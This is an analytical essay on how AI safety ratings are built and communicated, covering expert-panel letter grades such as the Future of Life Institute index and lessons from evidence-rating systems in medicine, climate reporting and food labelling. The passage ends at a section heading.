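The fraction "4 of 15" depends on who chose the 15. Artificial Analysis developed its list with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and 24 other organizations, mostly technology companies, supported the project. These organizations know technical risks well, and the list is explicitly meant for enterprises. A group of parents or patients would probably have written a different list, perhaps with emotional dependence on a chatbot near the top.

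Law is another possible source. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes a letter-grade index with dimensions taken from the EU AI Act, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the organization's own protocols. Legislators and judges answer to the public more directly than a company's partners do, though laws differ between countries and change slowly.

A list with a public source can still have gaps in practice. EuroSafeAI describes four equally weighted dimensions, but its overall scores match the average of only three. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 73, a B, is the average of 51, 96 and 71. One dimension therefore appears not to count towards the grade, which readers would notice only by doing the arithmetic.

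Outsiders can also check a developer's choice of tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the research organization Transluce in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the scope and quality of its internal alignment evaluations. Such a review could find harms the company overlooked, but no reviewer can list every harm in advance. A label can at least name the list of risks it uses and the most important ones that were not tested: "Tested for 4 of the 15 risk types that Artificial Analysis and its industry partners listed in December 2026. Not tested: bias, privacy and manipulation."

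## Grades from expert panels

Expert panels can consider things that tests using prompts don't measure, such as whether a company's employees can safely report a danger. How much trust a panel's grade deserves depends on how many experts gave it, how closely they agreed, and how much of the evidence anyone could check. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard leaves out nearly all of this information.

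### From seven reviewers to one letter

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a collection of facts about one practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its models. The institute's staff collected facts up to June 3, 2026 and gave them to seven reviewers, most of them professors. The reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain rather than one per indicator.

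The institute converts the letters into numbers on the scale American universities use, where A is 4.0, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, averages the six domain scores, and converts the result back into a letter.

The institute assigned domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain. The scorecard doesn't show how many reviewers graded each domain, although the number affects how much each reviewer influences the overall grade. Every domain counts for a sixth of that grade, so a reviewer in a domain with two reviewers has three times as much influence as a reviewer in a domain with six.

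The institute also set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so that the experts could emphasize whatever they considered most critical. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still give it different grades. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistent grading.

Four reviewers who all give a D produce the same domain score as two who give a C and two who give an F. Readers can't see how often reviewers disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but its comments include at least one example. For companies with little public information about whistleblowing, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation either.

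### A fall of 0.03 points

In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 points and a C+. In Summer 2026, OpenAI got 2.28 points and a C, with a downward arrow. The scores in both editions fit a rule in which each grade's point value is the minimum score for that grade, so a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute seems to have overlooked the change in one place, because the results text of the new report still has "C+" next to 2.28.

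A very small change of opinion could have reversed the decline. The institute hasn't published the number of reviewers per domain, so assume that there were five. If one of them raises OpenAI by one step in one domain, from C to C+, that reviewer's number rises by 0.3. The effect on the overall score is

0.3 ÷ 5 reviewers ÷ 6 domains = 0.01

Changing two of the 30 grades OpenAI would have received in this way would raise a score of exactly 2.28 to 2.30 and restore the C+. Two or three changes would be enough for any assumed number of reviewers from three to seven per domain.

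The letter grades also depend on the rule for converting scores. The Future of Life Institute treats each letter's value as a minimum. If it had used the nearest letter instead, OpenAI would have kept its C+, Anthropic, with 2.66, would have received a B-, and only Mistral would have failed, instead of three companies. Neither rule is wrong, but a headline about three failing grades depends on the choice. The rule is hard to work out from the institute's web page because the page lists values only for A, B, C, D and F.

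The arrows follow changes of letter, regardless of how far the score moved. The table leaves out Mistral, which was new to the index.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
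| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |

OpenAI and DeepSeek have the same arrow, although DeepSeek's score fell 18 times as far. Alibaba Cloud has no arrow, although its score fell nearly four times as far as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's overall result changed very little, but its grades in individual domains changed more. They rose in two domains (Current Harms and Existential Safety), fell in three and stayed the same in one. In Risk Assessment, OpenAI took first place even though its grade dropped from B to C+, because no competitor had a higher grade.

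Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the companies. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and on military use of AI. Because indicators have no fixed weights, nobody can calculate how much the new ones changed the grades. Two of the eight Winter reviewers also left the panel, and one new reviewer joined. Each domain has five reviewers, so if one who grades every domain were replaced by someone who consistently graded one step lower, every company's score would fall by 0.06, twice as much as OpenAI's fell.

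### Poor practice or silence

The institute relies mainly on public documents. Because companies control what they disclose, it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. It can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also leaves out some important practices. For example, no indicator covers what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The institute also warns that hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture may get too little credit, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements.

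To fill some of the gaps, the institute sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four did not. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores the survey can lose credit for not answering and also on other indicators where its answers would have helped.

The two companies that answered in only one of the two years saw their scores move in the direction this would predict. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in 2026, when it answered, and xAI's fell by 0.52 that year, when it didn't. This is weak evidence, because other things also changed for both companies. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of minors. Z.ai's score also fell, by 0.24, although it answered in both years.

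Disclosure had also influenced an earlier ranking. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, reported that OpenAI had moved into second place, partly because it had published its whistleblowing policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's report for that edition, OpenAI published it only after journalists revealed that the policy restricted what staff could say about the company. Publication was still useful to outsiders, but it isn't the same as treating whistleblowers well.

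An F can therefore mean very different things. In the Summer 2026 domain that covers whistleblowing, Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite what a reviewer described as retaliation against a whistleblower. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, although reviewers noted no reported retaliation at either company. A job applicant comparing the three companies would learn little from these grades.

Grades are also hard to compare between countries. In 2025 the institute cautioned that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. It now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. This should make the grades fairer, though each reviewer still decides how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

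### What graded companies say, and the case for harsh grades

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-source efforts like its own. Businesses that download its models can build in the safety controls they need, so Mistral argues that a few companies shouldn't decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a fair point about some safeguards, but Mistral could publish a safety framework and governance structure without closing its models, and the institute's first recommendation to the company is to publish both. xAI also failed, though its models are closed, and *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and the researcher who led its evidence-gathering both cautioned against blaming the low grades on open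 models.

Other companies have mostly avoided discussing their grades. The Reuters article *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reported that OpenAI pointed to its safety research and rigorous testing, while Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advanced. xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The other five companies did not respond.

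Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and the institute lists that statement among its own projects. A panel with different views might well have weighted the same facts differently, though that doesn't make these reviewers wrong.

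There is a good case for grading companies harshly on practices they don't disclose. A company can describe its own practices with far less effort than outsiders need to uncover them. If reviewers assumed average practice wherever they found nothing, the companies with the worst practices would gain most by publishing nothing. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure", and Tegmark told Axios that more than half the companies now answer the survey, compared with almost no interest at first. The assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) similarly gave security controls the lower score in ambiguous cases.

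This argument supports a low grade for transparency, but it doesn't show that a company's practices are dangerous just because it hasn't disclosed them. A grader could keep pressure on companies and still help readers by printing "F, no evidence published" when a company discloses nothing and "F, evidence of poor practice" when there are known failures. Even a well-documented grade describes a company, not a product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises buyers to use the index as a guide to how vendors govern themselves, and to ask separately for test results on the model they plan to use.

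### How far expert raters agree

Nobody outside the institute can calculate how closely its reviewers agreed, but other studies give some idea. Raters agree most often on narrow factual questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and pairs of scorers gave the same score 89.4 percent of the time. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), attributed its scorers' infrequent disagreements partly to precise definitions and yes-or-no scoring.

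Agreement drops when the question or the evidence is vague. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), two researchers gave matching scores in 75.6 percent of 480 cases. They traced many of their disagreements to ambiguous commitments and uneven company documentation. In the study of security controls, two assessors using a scale from 0 to 3 matched on 60 percent of 30 scores and differed by more than one level on only one. They tended to disagree where a document described a control but gave nothing concrete to inspect, a problem the institute's reviewers often face too.

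Agreement percentages from different scales aren't directly comparable, since two people choosing between yes and no will often match by chance. Still, the institute's grades seem hard to agree on, because its reviewers choose from 13 letter grades, combine between 4 and 10 indicators, and decide for themselves which indicators matter.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI answers about mental health. The researchers measured reliability, which is 1 when differences in scores come entirely from the answers and 0 when they come entirely from the raters. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.087. Averaging more experts helps, according to a standard formula in which k is the number of experts and r is the reliability of one:

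reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three experts this gives 0.22, which matches the study's result. Seven experts would reach only 0.40, and reaching 0.75 would take about 32. On the question with the highest agreement, seven experts would reach about 0.75. A panel of seven can therefore be large enough for some questions and much too small for others.

The experts in that study disagreed because they held different views of what AI should do in mental health care, so an average of their scores may describe a position that none of them holds. Something similar could happen when one reviewer thinks a company should pause development and another thinks it should improve its monitoring. More precise instructions could reduce scoring differences caused by carelessness, but they can't settle a disagreement about values.

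Even perfect agreement among raters that a company has published a policy doesn't show whether the policy works. The institute's reviewers can consider quality, but readers can't trace a letter grade back to anyone's reasoning the way they can with the checklist scores for safety frameworks.

### Showing the weight of a panel grade

The simplest improvement would be to print the number of reviewers and the range of their grades beside each domain grade. With invented figures, an entry might read, "Safety Frameworks: C. Five experts graded this domain, and their grades ranged from D to B." The institute could do this without naming anyone. It hasn't explained why it keeps the grades confidential, but a likely reason is that reviewers can judge companies more freely if nobody can link them to a grade. A range from only two reviewers would reveal both grades, though not who gave which.

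A range is also easier for non-experts to understand than an agreement statistic, and it is more stable in small samples. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters gave the same score to five of seven items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74, but it would have been 0.87 if they had agreed on one more item. The paper recommends reading the number of matching scores alongside kappa. A range still has to come with the reviewers' names or backgrounds, because like-minded reviewers may agree closely on a grade that other experts would dispute.

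Graders need to keep each panelist's scores to show readers how well the panel agreed. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) kept only its panel's averages, so it couldn't calculate agreement. It also warns of a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Anthropic leads five of the institute's six domains, which could reflect better practices, a halo effect or both, and individual grades would help show which.

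Readers also need to know what share of the indicators rests on evidence verified by someone outside the company. Four of the institute's 37 indicators are results from outside benchmarks. At least four more are simple facts, such as whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for AI. Many of the others depend on the company's own account or on press reports. Verified facts aren't always the most important ones, so reporting the share separately for each domain would work best.

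Companies could help check the rest. After seeing their draft scores for the 2025 transparency index, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators. This suggests that outsiders who rely only on public documents can miss a good deal, although a company's correction is still its own claim until someone verifies it.

Finally, an arrow should appear only when a score has moved by more than reviewers' ordinary differences could explain. Suppose five reviewers grade each domain independently, and their grades typically differ from the domain average by 0.7 points, about two letter steps. The typical error in an overall score is then 0.7 ÷ √30, or about 0.13 points, and the 95 percent margin for a change between two editions is about 0.35 points. Under these invented assumptions, only xAI and DeepSeek would keep their arrows. The real threshold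 could be lower, because a returning reviewer is probably about as strict as before. It could also be higher, because someone who is strict in one domain is probably strict in others. The institute could avoid part of the problem by calculating trends from the six reviewers who served on both panels, using only the domains they graded both times. For OpenAI, the scorecard could then print "little changed" instead of an arrow.

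## Rating the evidence separately, in words, letters and symbols

The size of a test, an unchecked judge model and an untested language all affect how far readers should trust a safety grade, but few readers will work through such details. A publisher can sum them up in an evidence rating, a second mark that shows how good the evidence is, regardless of how well the product did. Medicine, education and climate science all use marks like this. US food regulators tested such ratings on thousands of shoppers, with discouraging results.

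### GRADE: how medical panels rate certainty

Many panels that write medical guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the two are probably quite different. Panels rate each outcome separately, so the evidence that a drug prevents strokes can be "high" while the evidence about its side effects is "low".

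A panel starts randomized trials at "high" and studies that only observe what happens to patients at "low". It then considers five possible problems and usually lowers the rating by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one. It can also raise the rating of observational studies, for example if the effect is very large. All five problems have close equivalents in AI testing.

| Reason to lower the rating | Example in medicine | Example for an AI safety claim |
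|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting | Nobody checked the judge model, or the model had seen the prompts in training |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody knows why | Two tests of the same harm give failure rates of 1 and 8 percent |
| Indirectness | The trials studied adults, but the claim is about children | The prompts were single English questions, but the claim is about long conversations in Spanish |
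| Imprecision | The interval includes both a large benefit and none | There were 3 failures in 100 prompts |
| Publication bias | Researchers left unfavourable trials unpublished | A developer ran ten tests and published the best six |

The right starting level for an AI test is less obvious. GRADE's usual starting levels are for comparisons between treatments, but a failure rate is more like a forecast of how many patients will fall ill. For such forecasts, GRADE lets well-run observational studies start at "high", and a grader could treat a well-designed AI test the same way.

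Suppose a publisher claims that a chatbot gives unsafe answers to fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests from teenagers. In a test of 10,000 prompts, the chatbot gave 50 unsafe answers. The rating starts at "high" and drops to "low", losing one level for risk of bias because nobody checked the judge model, and another for indirectness because adults wrote all the prompts. It loses nothing for imprecision, because the confidence interval is only about 0.4 to 0.7 percent. Another 100,000 prompts of the same kind would leave the rating at "low", but a proper check of the judge model could raise it to "moderate".

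The rating applies to a claim rather than to a test. Results from a saturated test could support a high rating for the claim "rarely fails" and a low one for "safer than its rivals", and a single rating for the whole product would hide that difference.

If a safety label showed both a range and a GRADE-style rating, a small sample would count against the evidence twice. Four of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating concern indirect uncertainty, but the fifth, imprecision, is direct uncertainty, which the range already shows. It would be simpler to leave imprecision out of the rating whenever the label prints a range. The rating also depends on judgement. Two careful panels can disagree about whether a problem should lower it by one level or two, so a label should give the main reason for any lowered rating.

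### Padlocks, and when to withhold a result

The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, summarizes research on teaching methods for schools. For each method it shows the average effect in months of extra progress, the cost in pound signs, and how secure the evidence is, as up to five padlocks. The number of padlocks depends first on how many studies there are. A method can then lose padlocks if, for example, many of the studies were not randomized or people connected with the method evaluated it.

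When there are too few suitable studies, the foundation describes the impact as unclear and the evidence as insufficient, and doesn't print a figure for months of progress. When evidence is very thin, this seems better than printing a figure with a warning beside it, because a head teacher could repeat the figure without the warning.

AI graders could adopt a similar rule and withhold a grade whenever the interval spans several grades. The chatbot with 2 unsafe answers to 100 prompts, whose interval spanned four grades, would then get "not enough evidence to grade". But the rule shouldn't protect clearly bad products. If a chatbot gave 20 unsafe answers to 100 prompts, its true failure rate would probably be between 13 and 29 percent, which is enough for a warning. A company could also avoid a bad grade by giving testers little access, so a publisher should say why the evidence is limited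 and report any serious failures it found.

### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", is how well supported a finding is. The IPCC bases it on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree. It generally uses a likelihood term only when confidence is high, which avoids giving a number that the evidence can't support.

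Experiments with lay readers have mostly tested the likelihood terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each term was meant to convey. Their estimates were much closer to 50 percent than the official definitions, so they underestimated the probability meant by "very likely" and overestimated the one meant by "very unlikely". Letting readers consult the IPCC's table of definitions did little to correct this, but printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence helped. A later study by Budescu's group found the same pattern in 24 countries.

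An AI grader who defines "limited evidence" on a methods page should therefore expect most readers to use their own definition. These experiments don't show whether lay readers can distinguish confidence from likelihood. The two scales share words such as "very", and readers of AI grades could easily mistake "low risk, low confidence" for two opinions about the same thing.

### Letter grades for the science behind food claims

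American food companies may print health claims such as "calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis". Under a 1990 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized only claims with "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency couldn't ban weaker claims without considering whether a disclaimer would stop them from misleading people. The FDA then had to find disclaimers that worked. The FDA's *Qualified Health Claims in Food Labeling* (2005) describes the four levels it used. Level A claims met the full standard, and scientists' comfort with the other claims was moderate or good (B), low (C) or extremely low (D).

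*Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts* (Derby and Levy, 2005) tested four ways of showing these levels, with 1,920 shoppers in five American malls. Each shopper saw mock labels for two foods, one with a disclaimer and one without. The claims on the labels linked calcium in orange juice with osteoporosis, omega-3 in tuna with heart disease, selenium in eggs with cancer, and lycopene in spaghetti sauce with cancer. Shoppers rated how certain the science was from 1 to 7, then saw the nutrition panel and rated the food's health benefits.

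The table shows how much perceived certainty changed from level B to level D, in standard deviations (the typical spread of answers). A positive trend means certainty fell as the stated evidence became weaker, as it should.

| Format | How it showed level B | Trend | More than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, then caveat | The evidence is "promising but not conclusive" | 0.05 | No |
| Caveat, then claim | "Promising but not conclusive" evidence suggests the claim | −0.02 | No |
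| Letter in a sentence | The FDA gave the evidence a "B" on a scale from A to D | 0.24 | Yes |
| Letter in a chart | A tick beside "B. Moderate Evidence" in a list of four | 0.33 | Yes |

Shoppers could tell a B from a D, but not "promising but not conclusive" from "very limited and preliminary". The letters may not be the only reason, because both letter formats also showed or described the whole scale, while the wordings did not indicate that there were other levels. Someone who reads only "limited and inconclusive" cannot know that it is the third of four levels.

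The letters caused a different problem, because some disclaimers meant to weaken a claim strengthened it. In line with the rules for real labels, the best-supported claims carried no grade or disclaimer. Yet when tuna carried a B or eggs carried a C, shoppers thought the science was more certain than when the same claim appeared with no grade. Only the D on spaghetti sauce reduced certainty below that of the ungraded claim.

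This seems to conflict with Schneider and colleagues' finding that readers place undescribed evidence nearer to "high" than to "low". The difference may be due to the source of the claim, since Schneider's readers saw a health statistic and the shoppers saw a seller's claim on a package. Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers treat health claims as marketing and may take a mild disclaimer as a sign that the manufacturer is being balanced. Pauline Ippolito of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, gave a simpler explanation at a public meeting (FDA, 2005). She said that the ungraded claims didn't mention science, so shoppers had no basis for judging how strong it was.

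More information didn't solve the problem either. Some shoppers read a one-page summary of the evidence before seeing a label that stated only the amount of the nutrient. Even when the summary stressed major weaknesses, these shoppers considered the science no less certain than people who had seen only the ungraded claim. In another version, the claim said "reduces the risk" instead of "may reduce the risk". This made the science seem slightly more certain, though the difference could be due to chance. But people rated the food as less important to a healthy diet. Derby and Levy think a claim that sounds exaggerated can provoke resistance.

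### The industry survey and the FDA's second attempt

The International Food Information Council, a non-profit funded by the food industry, ran a similar online survey of about 5,600 people and included an explicit A. Only 22 percent of participants put the four wordings in the right order, which is very poor, though better than the roughly 4 percent expected from guessing. According to the FTC's *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), a staff comment comparing five studies, a third of the participants ranked the weakest claim as the most certain. Even among the quarter who found the task easy, only 32 percent got it right.

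People distinguished all four levels when they saw the ticked chart, but when the letter appeared in a sentence, they distinguished only A or B from C or D. To them, the ungraded top-level claim seemed about as well supported as a claim graded C.

The FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* then tested ways to fix the missing A. In spring 2007, 7,440 people each saw one of 124 versions of a label online. One set used the agency's existing wording, another added "very strong scientific evidence suggests" to the top claims, and a third gave every claim a letter after the phrase "FDA says that the science behind this claim is". The next table shows how the letters on food labels changed people's ratings, compared with the same claim without a grade. The evidence scale ran from 1 to 5. Levels A and D each had two different claims. An asterisk marks differences unlikely to be due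 to chance.

| Grade | Rating of the evidence | Expected protection against the disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.48*, +0.09 | +0.34, +0.33 |
| B | −0.23 | +0.92* |
| C | −1.22* | +0.54* |
| D | −2.22*, −2.58* | −0.29, −0.47* |

The row for C is the most worrying, because people who saw a C understood that the evidence was weak but still thought the food was more likely to protect them than people who saw no grade did. Readers can therefore understand an evidence rating and still draw the wrong conclusion about the product. The mention of the FDA may have made the claim sound official.

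On dietary supplements, the letters separated all four levels, but people again thought the evidence was stronger when they saw a B than when they saw no grade. The wordings worked better than in the earlier study, especially on foods, although on supplements people saw little difference between levels A, B and C. Each level used a different nutrient, so people's existing beliefs about oats or green tea may explain some of the differences between levels. The FDA concluded that no scheme was entirely effective and that none consistently separated A from B, the distinction that mattered most legally. The agency dropped its letter ranking in 2009.

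Strong wording can work better. In FTC staff tests of advertisements for a fictional vitamin supplement, 58 percent of people thought scientists were sure about a claim that began "Scientists have now proven". That fell to 22 percent when the evidence "looks promising", 10 percent when it was "too early to tell for sure", and 5 percent when a boxed warning added that most studies had found no benefit. These versions described what scientists knew in whole sentences, which are much easier to tell apart than "limited" and "very limited". But the strongest wording overstated the science, so a label could not simply copy it.

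A format can also convey the right level of certainty on average while misleading many readers. In Derby and Levy's study, 40 percent of shoppers who saw a D in a sentence about spaghetti sauce rated the certainty of the science at 5 or more out of 7.

### Did readers take the grade as a verdict on the product?

Shoppers can easily read a grade for evidence as a grade for the product, particularly since American shops already sell Grade A eggs and butter. In the industry survey, some low letters made foods seem less healthy, safe or well made, and made people less willing to buy them. Wendy Reinhardt Kapsak, who presented the survey at the meeting, also described focus groups in which people compared two otherwise identical products and preferred the one with no claim to the one whose claim had a D. Shoppers who choose this way penalize a manufacturer for disclosing weak evidence about a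 benefit that the other product doesn't claim.

The survey's evidence on safety and quality is weaker than it first appears. Dennis Murphy, an FTC economist, pointed out at the same meeting that the survey compared claims in different formats, for example a C in a sentence with a B-level claim in words. The FTC staff later found no significant difference in perceived quality or safety between foods with letter-graded claims and foods with claims that gave only the amount of a nutrient.

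The FDA's second study also had mixed results. Compared with labels that made no claim, a D lowered the perceived quality of foods by nearly half a point, and an A raised the perceived quality of supplements by 0.6 to 0.95 points. Some D-level wordings also lowered perceived quality, by up to 0.8 points, so letters weren't the only cause. Perceived safety hardly changed, differing clearly in only one of 12 comparisons between letter grades and no claim.

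The FDA also tried adding a note that the grade did not rate the product's quality, safety or overall healthfulness, but found that the note had no significant effect on any rating. A footnote explaining that "C" refers to the evidence is therefore a poor safeguard for a label that people are likely to misread.

### Plain language, GRADE wording and margins of error

Newer trials tested what people understood when a text described both the quality of the evidence and the statistical range. In March 2025, Holst's *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reported two parallel trials that six researchers ran in the United States and Norway. Participants read a short summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. The researchers randomized 730 Americans and 497 Norwegians, and analysed the answers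 of 543 and 452 after excluding people for reasons such as answering too fast or failing attention checks.

The summary had six versions. Two described the overall uncertainty in standard GRADE wording, two described it in everyday language, and two didn't describe it. One version in each pair also gave the margin of error. The researchers asked how sure people were about the effect of wearing glasses. The table shows the share who chose the correct answer given the evidence, "mixed but more unsure than sure".

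| Description of the evidence | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 22% | 43% | 46% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

Across both countries, plain language without a margin of error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.8 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). GRADE wording had no clear effect. Plain language also raised the share of Americans who agreed that not enough was known to be sure, from 67% to 89%. It made no difference in Norway, where 81% agreed without any help. Descriptions of the uncertainty about harms made only small differences.

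When the summary also gave the margin of error, plain language lost most of its advantage. More people then answered "very unsure", which was too pessimistic. They may have added the two warnings together. Each of the six groups had only about 70 to 100 people in each country, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, accurate information made some readers too distrustful.

Without the margin of error, though, fewer people understood how large or small the effect might be. When Holst's team asked which statement about the effect's possible size best fitted the summary, between 21 and 36 percent of people who saw the margin answered correctly, compared with at most 4 percent of those who didn't. The margin therefore conveyed something that words about quality could not, but only to a minority. This may be partly because about half the participants in both countries had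 got at least one of three simple number questions wrong.

### An evidence rating beside a safety grade

Letters are probably the wrong choice for an evidence rating if the safety grade is also a letter. Someone who reads "Safety: B. Evidence: D" might average the two, mistake the D for a second safety grade, or remember only one of them. A company could also get an F for safety based on excellent evidence, and "F, A" might baffle a hurried reader. The Future of Life Institute already grades companies with letters, so adding lettered evidence ratings to its scorecard would create this problem.

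The FTC staff suggested testing stars, ticks, numbers or a thermometer, or keeping the ticked chart and removing its letters. Each symbol has its own associations. Stars look like customer reviews, and a padlock beside software suggests that it is secure against hackers. A short phrase with its place on the scale, such as "Evidence: limited (level 2 of 4)", seems safer. It names what is being rated and, unlike the FDA's failed wordings, shows that there are other levels.

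The food studies also suggest that every grade should carry a rating, even those with the strongest evidence. If only grades with weaker evidence had one, readers might treat "moderate evidence" as a bonus, as the shoppers did with a B. A rating's effect could depend on who publishes the grade. A developer's claim that its own chatbot is safe resembles a claim on a food package, so a middling rating from an outsider might raise trust in it. A grade from an independent laboratory is closer to the health statistics in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, where labels casting doubt on the evidence lowered trust.

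Four levels may also be too many. Shoppers often distinguished only two or three, and they had the most trouble telling the top level from the one just below it. Two levels and a refusal to grade would be easier to understand. But a coarse scale gives publishers less incentive to improve their evidence, because a grader who validates a judge model might see no change in the rating. The reason printed beside the rating could show the improvement instead.

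All these recommendations rest on inferences that nobody appears to have tested with AI grades. The food claims promised a benefit, and a shopper who trusts a weak claim about omega-3 loses very little. Parents choosing a chatbot may read a warning about evidence much more carefully, or be frightened by it. The raters in the food studies spoke for a regulator that most Americans had heard of, and AI graders have no comparable authority. None of the studies placed an evidence rating next to a separate safety grade, so it is only a reasonable guess that readers would confuse two sets of letters. The studies also measured impressions rather than purchases.

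Researchers could start with a simple test, the sorting task from the industry survey. If most people can't put four proposed evidence ratings in order when shown them side by side, the ratings are unlikely to work on separate products. A more demanding test would ask people to choose between a chatbot graded "Very Good" on weak evidence and one graded "Good" on strong evidence, with the evidence rating shown as a letter, a phrase or a row of bars. Researchers could then count how many people thought weak evidence meant an unsafe product and how many ignored the evidence rating.

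## What drug labelling has tried

An evidence rating reduces a body of evidence to one word or symbol. Two American doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, spent years on a fuller label for prescription drugs, which gives the main results as plain numbers and says in short sentences what nobody knows yet. In randomized trials, most people could understand the numbers, and the sentences changed their choices. Some of this should apply to AI, because safety tests, like drug trials, often measure a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and they can't show how a new product will perform once millions of people use it.

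### The Drug Facts Box

In *The Drug Facts Box* (2013), Schwartz and Woloshin describe a one-page summary of one use of one drug. They modelled it on the nutrition panel on food packages, according to the Institute of Medicine's workshop summary *The Challenge of Communication* (2007). An early version began with what the drug was for, followed by a table with one column for people who took the drug and another for people who didn't. Each row gave the share of each group that had a particular benefit or side effect.

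The second column matters because advertisements often give only a relative change. One claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The absolute risk fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percent over four years, so about 13 people in 1,000 avoided a stroke. A claim that a chatbot gives "half as many unsafe answers" has the same problem, because it could mean a fall from 20 percent to 10 or from 0.2 percent to 0.1.

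Side effects need a comparison too. In trials of Abilify as an addition to antidepressants, 25 percent of people who took it developed severe restlessness, compared with 4 percent on a placebo (a dummy pill). Two journal articles nevertheless called the drug "well tolerated". Its benefit was modest, at 3 extra points of improvement on a 60-point depression scale.

The box can also show how many people a study included and how long it lasted. Schwartz and Woloshin give an example for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. A sentence above the table explains that 942 people entered a two-year trial and that the results come from the end of the first year.

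| After one year | Tysabri | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People with no relapses | 76% | 53% |
| Change in disability | Unknown | Unknown |

A note below says that other drugs for the disease had two years of results, and that Tysabri's approval depends on its benefit lasting two years too. The "unknown" row may be the most useful part, because without it, a patient might assume that fewer relapses meant less disability.

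Filling in a fixed table can also help experts notice omissions. While preparing a box for the cancer drug Zometa, Schwartz and Woloshin found that the death rate had risen from 19 to 33 percent with a higher, unapproved dose. The official label warned that this dose could damage the kidneys but didn't mention the deaths.

Someone still has to choose which rows to include. For Zometa, the two doctors included a life-threatening side effect if chance alone would produce a difference that large up to half the time, but for milder symptoms their limit was one time in five. People at the workshop worried that adjusting statistical limits this way could damage the integrity of the process. The principle still seems right for AI, because a possible failure that could kill someone deserves a mention on weaker evidence than a rude answer does.

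### What readers did with the box

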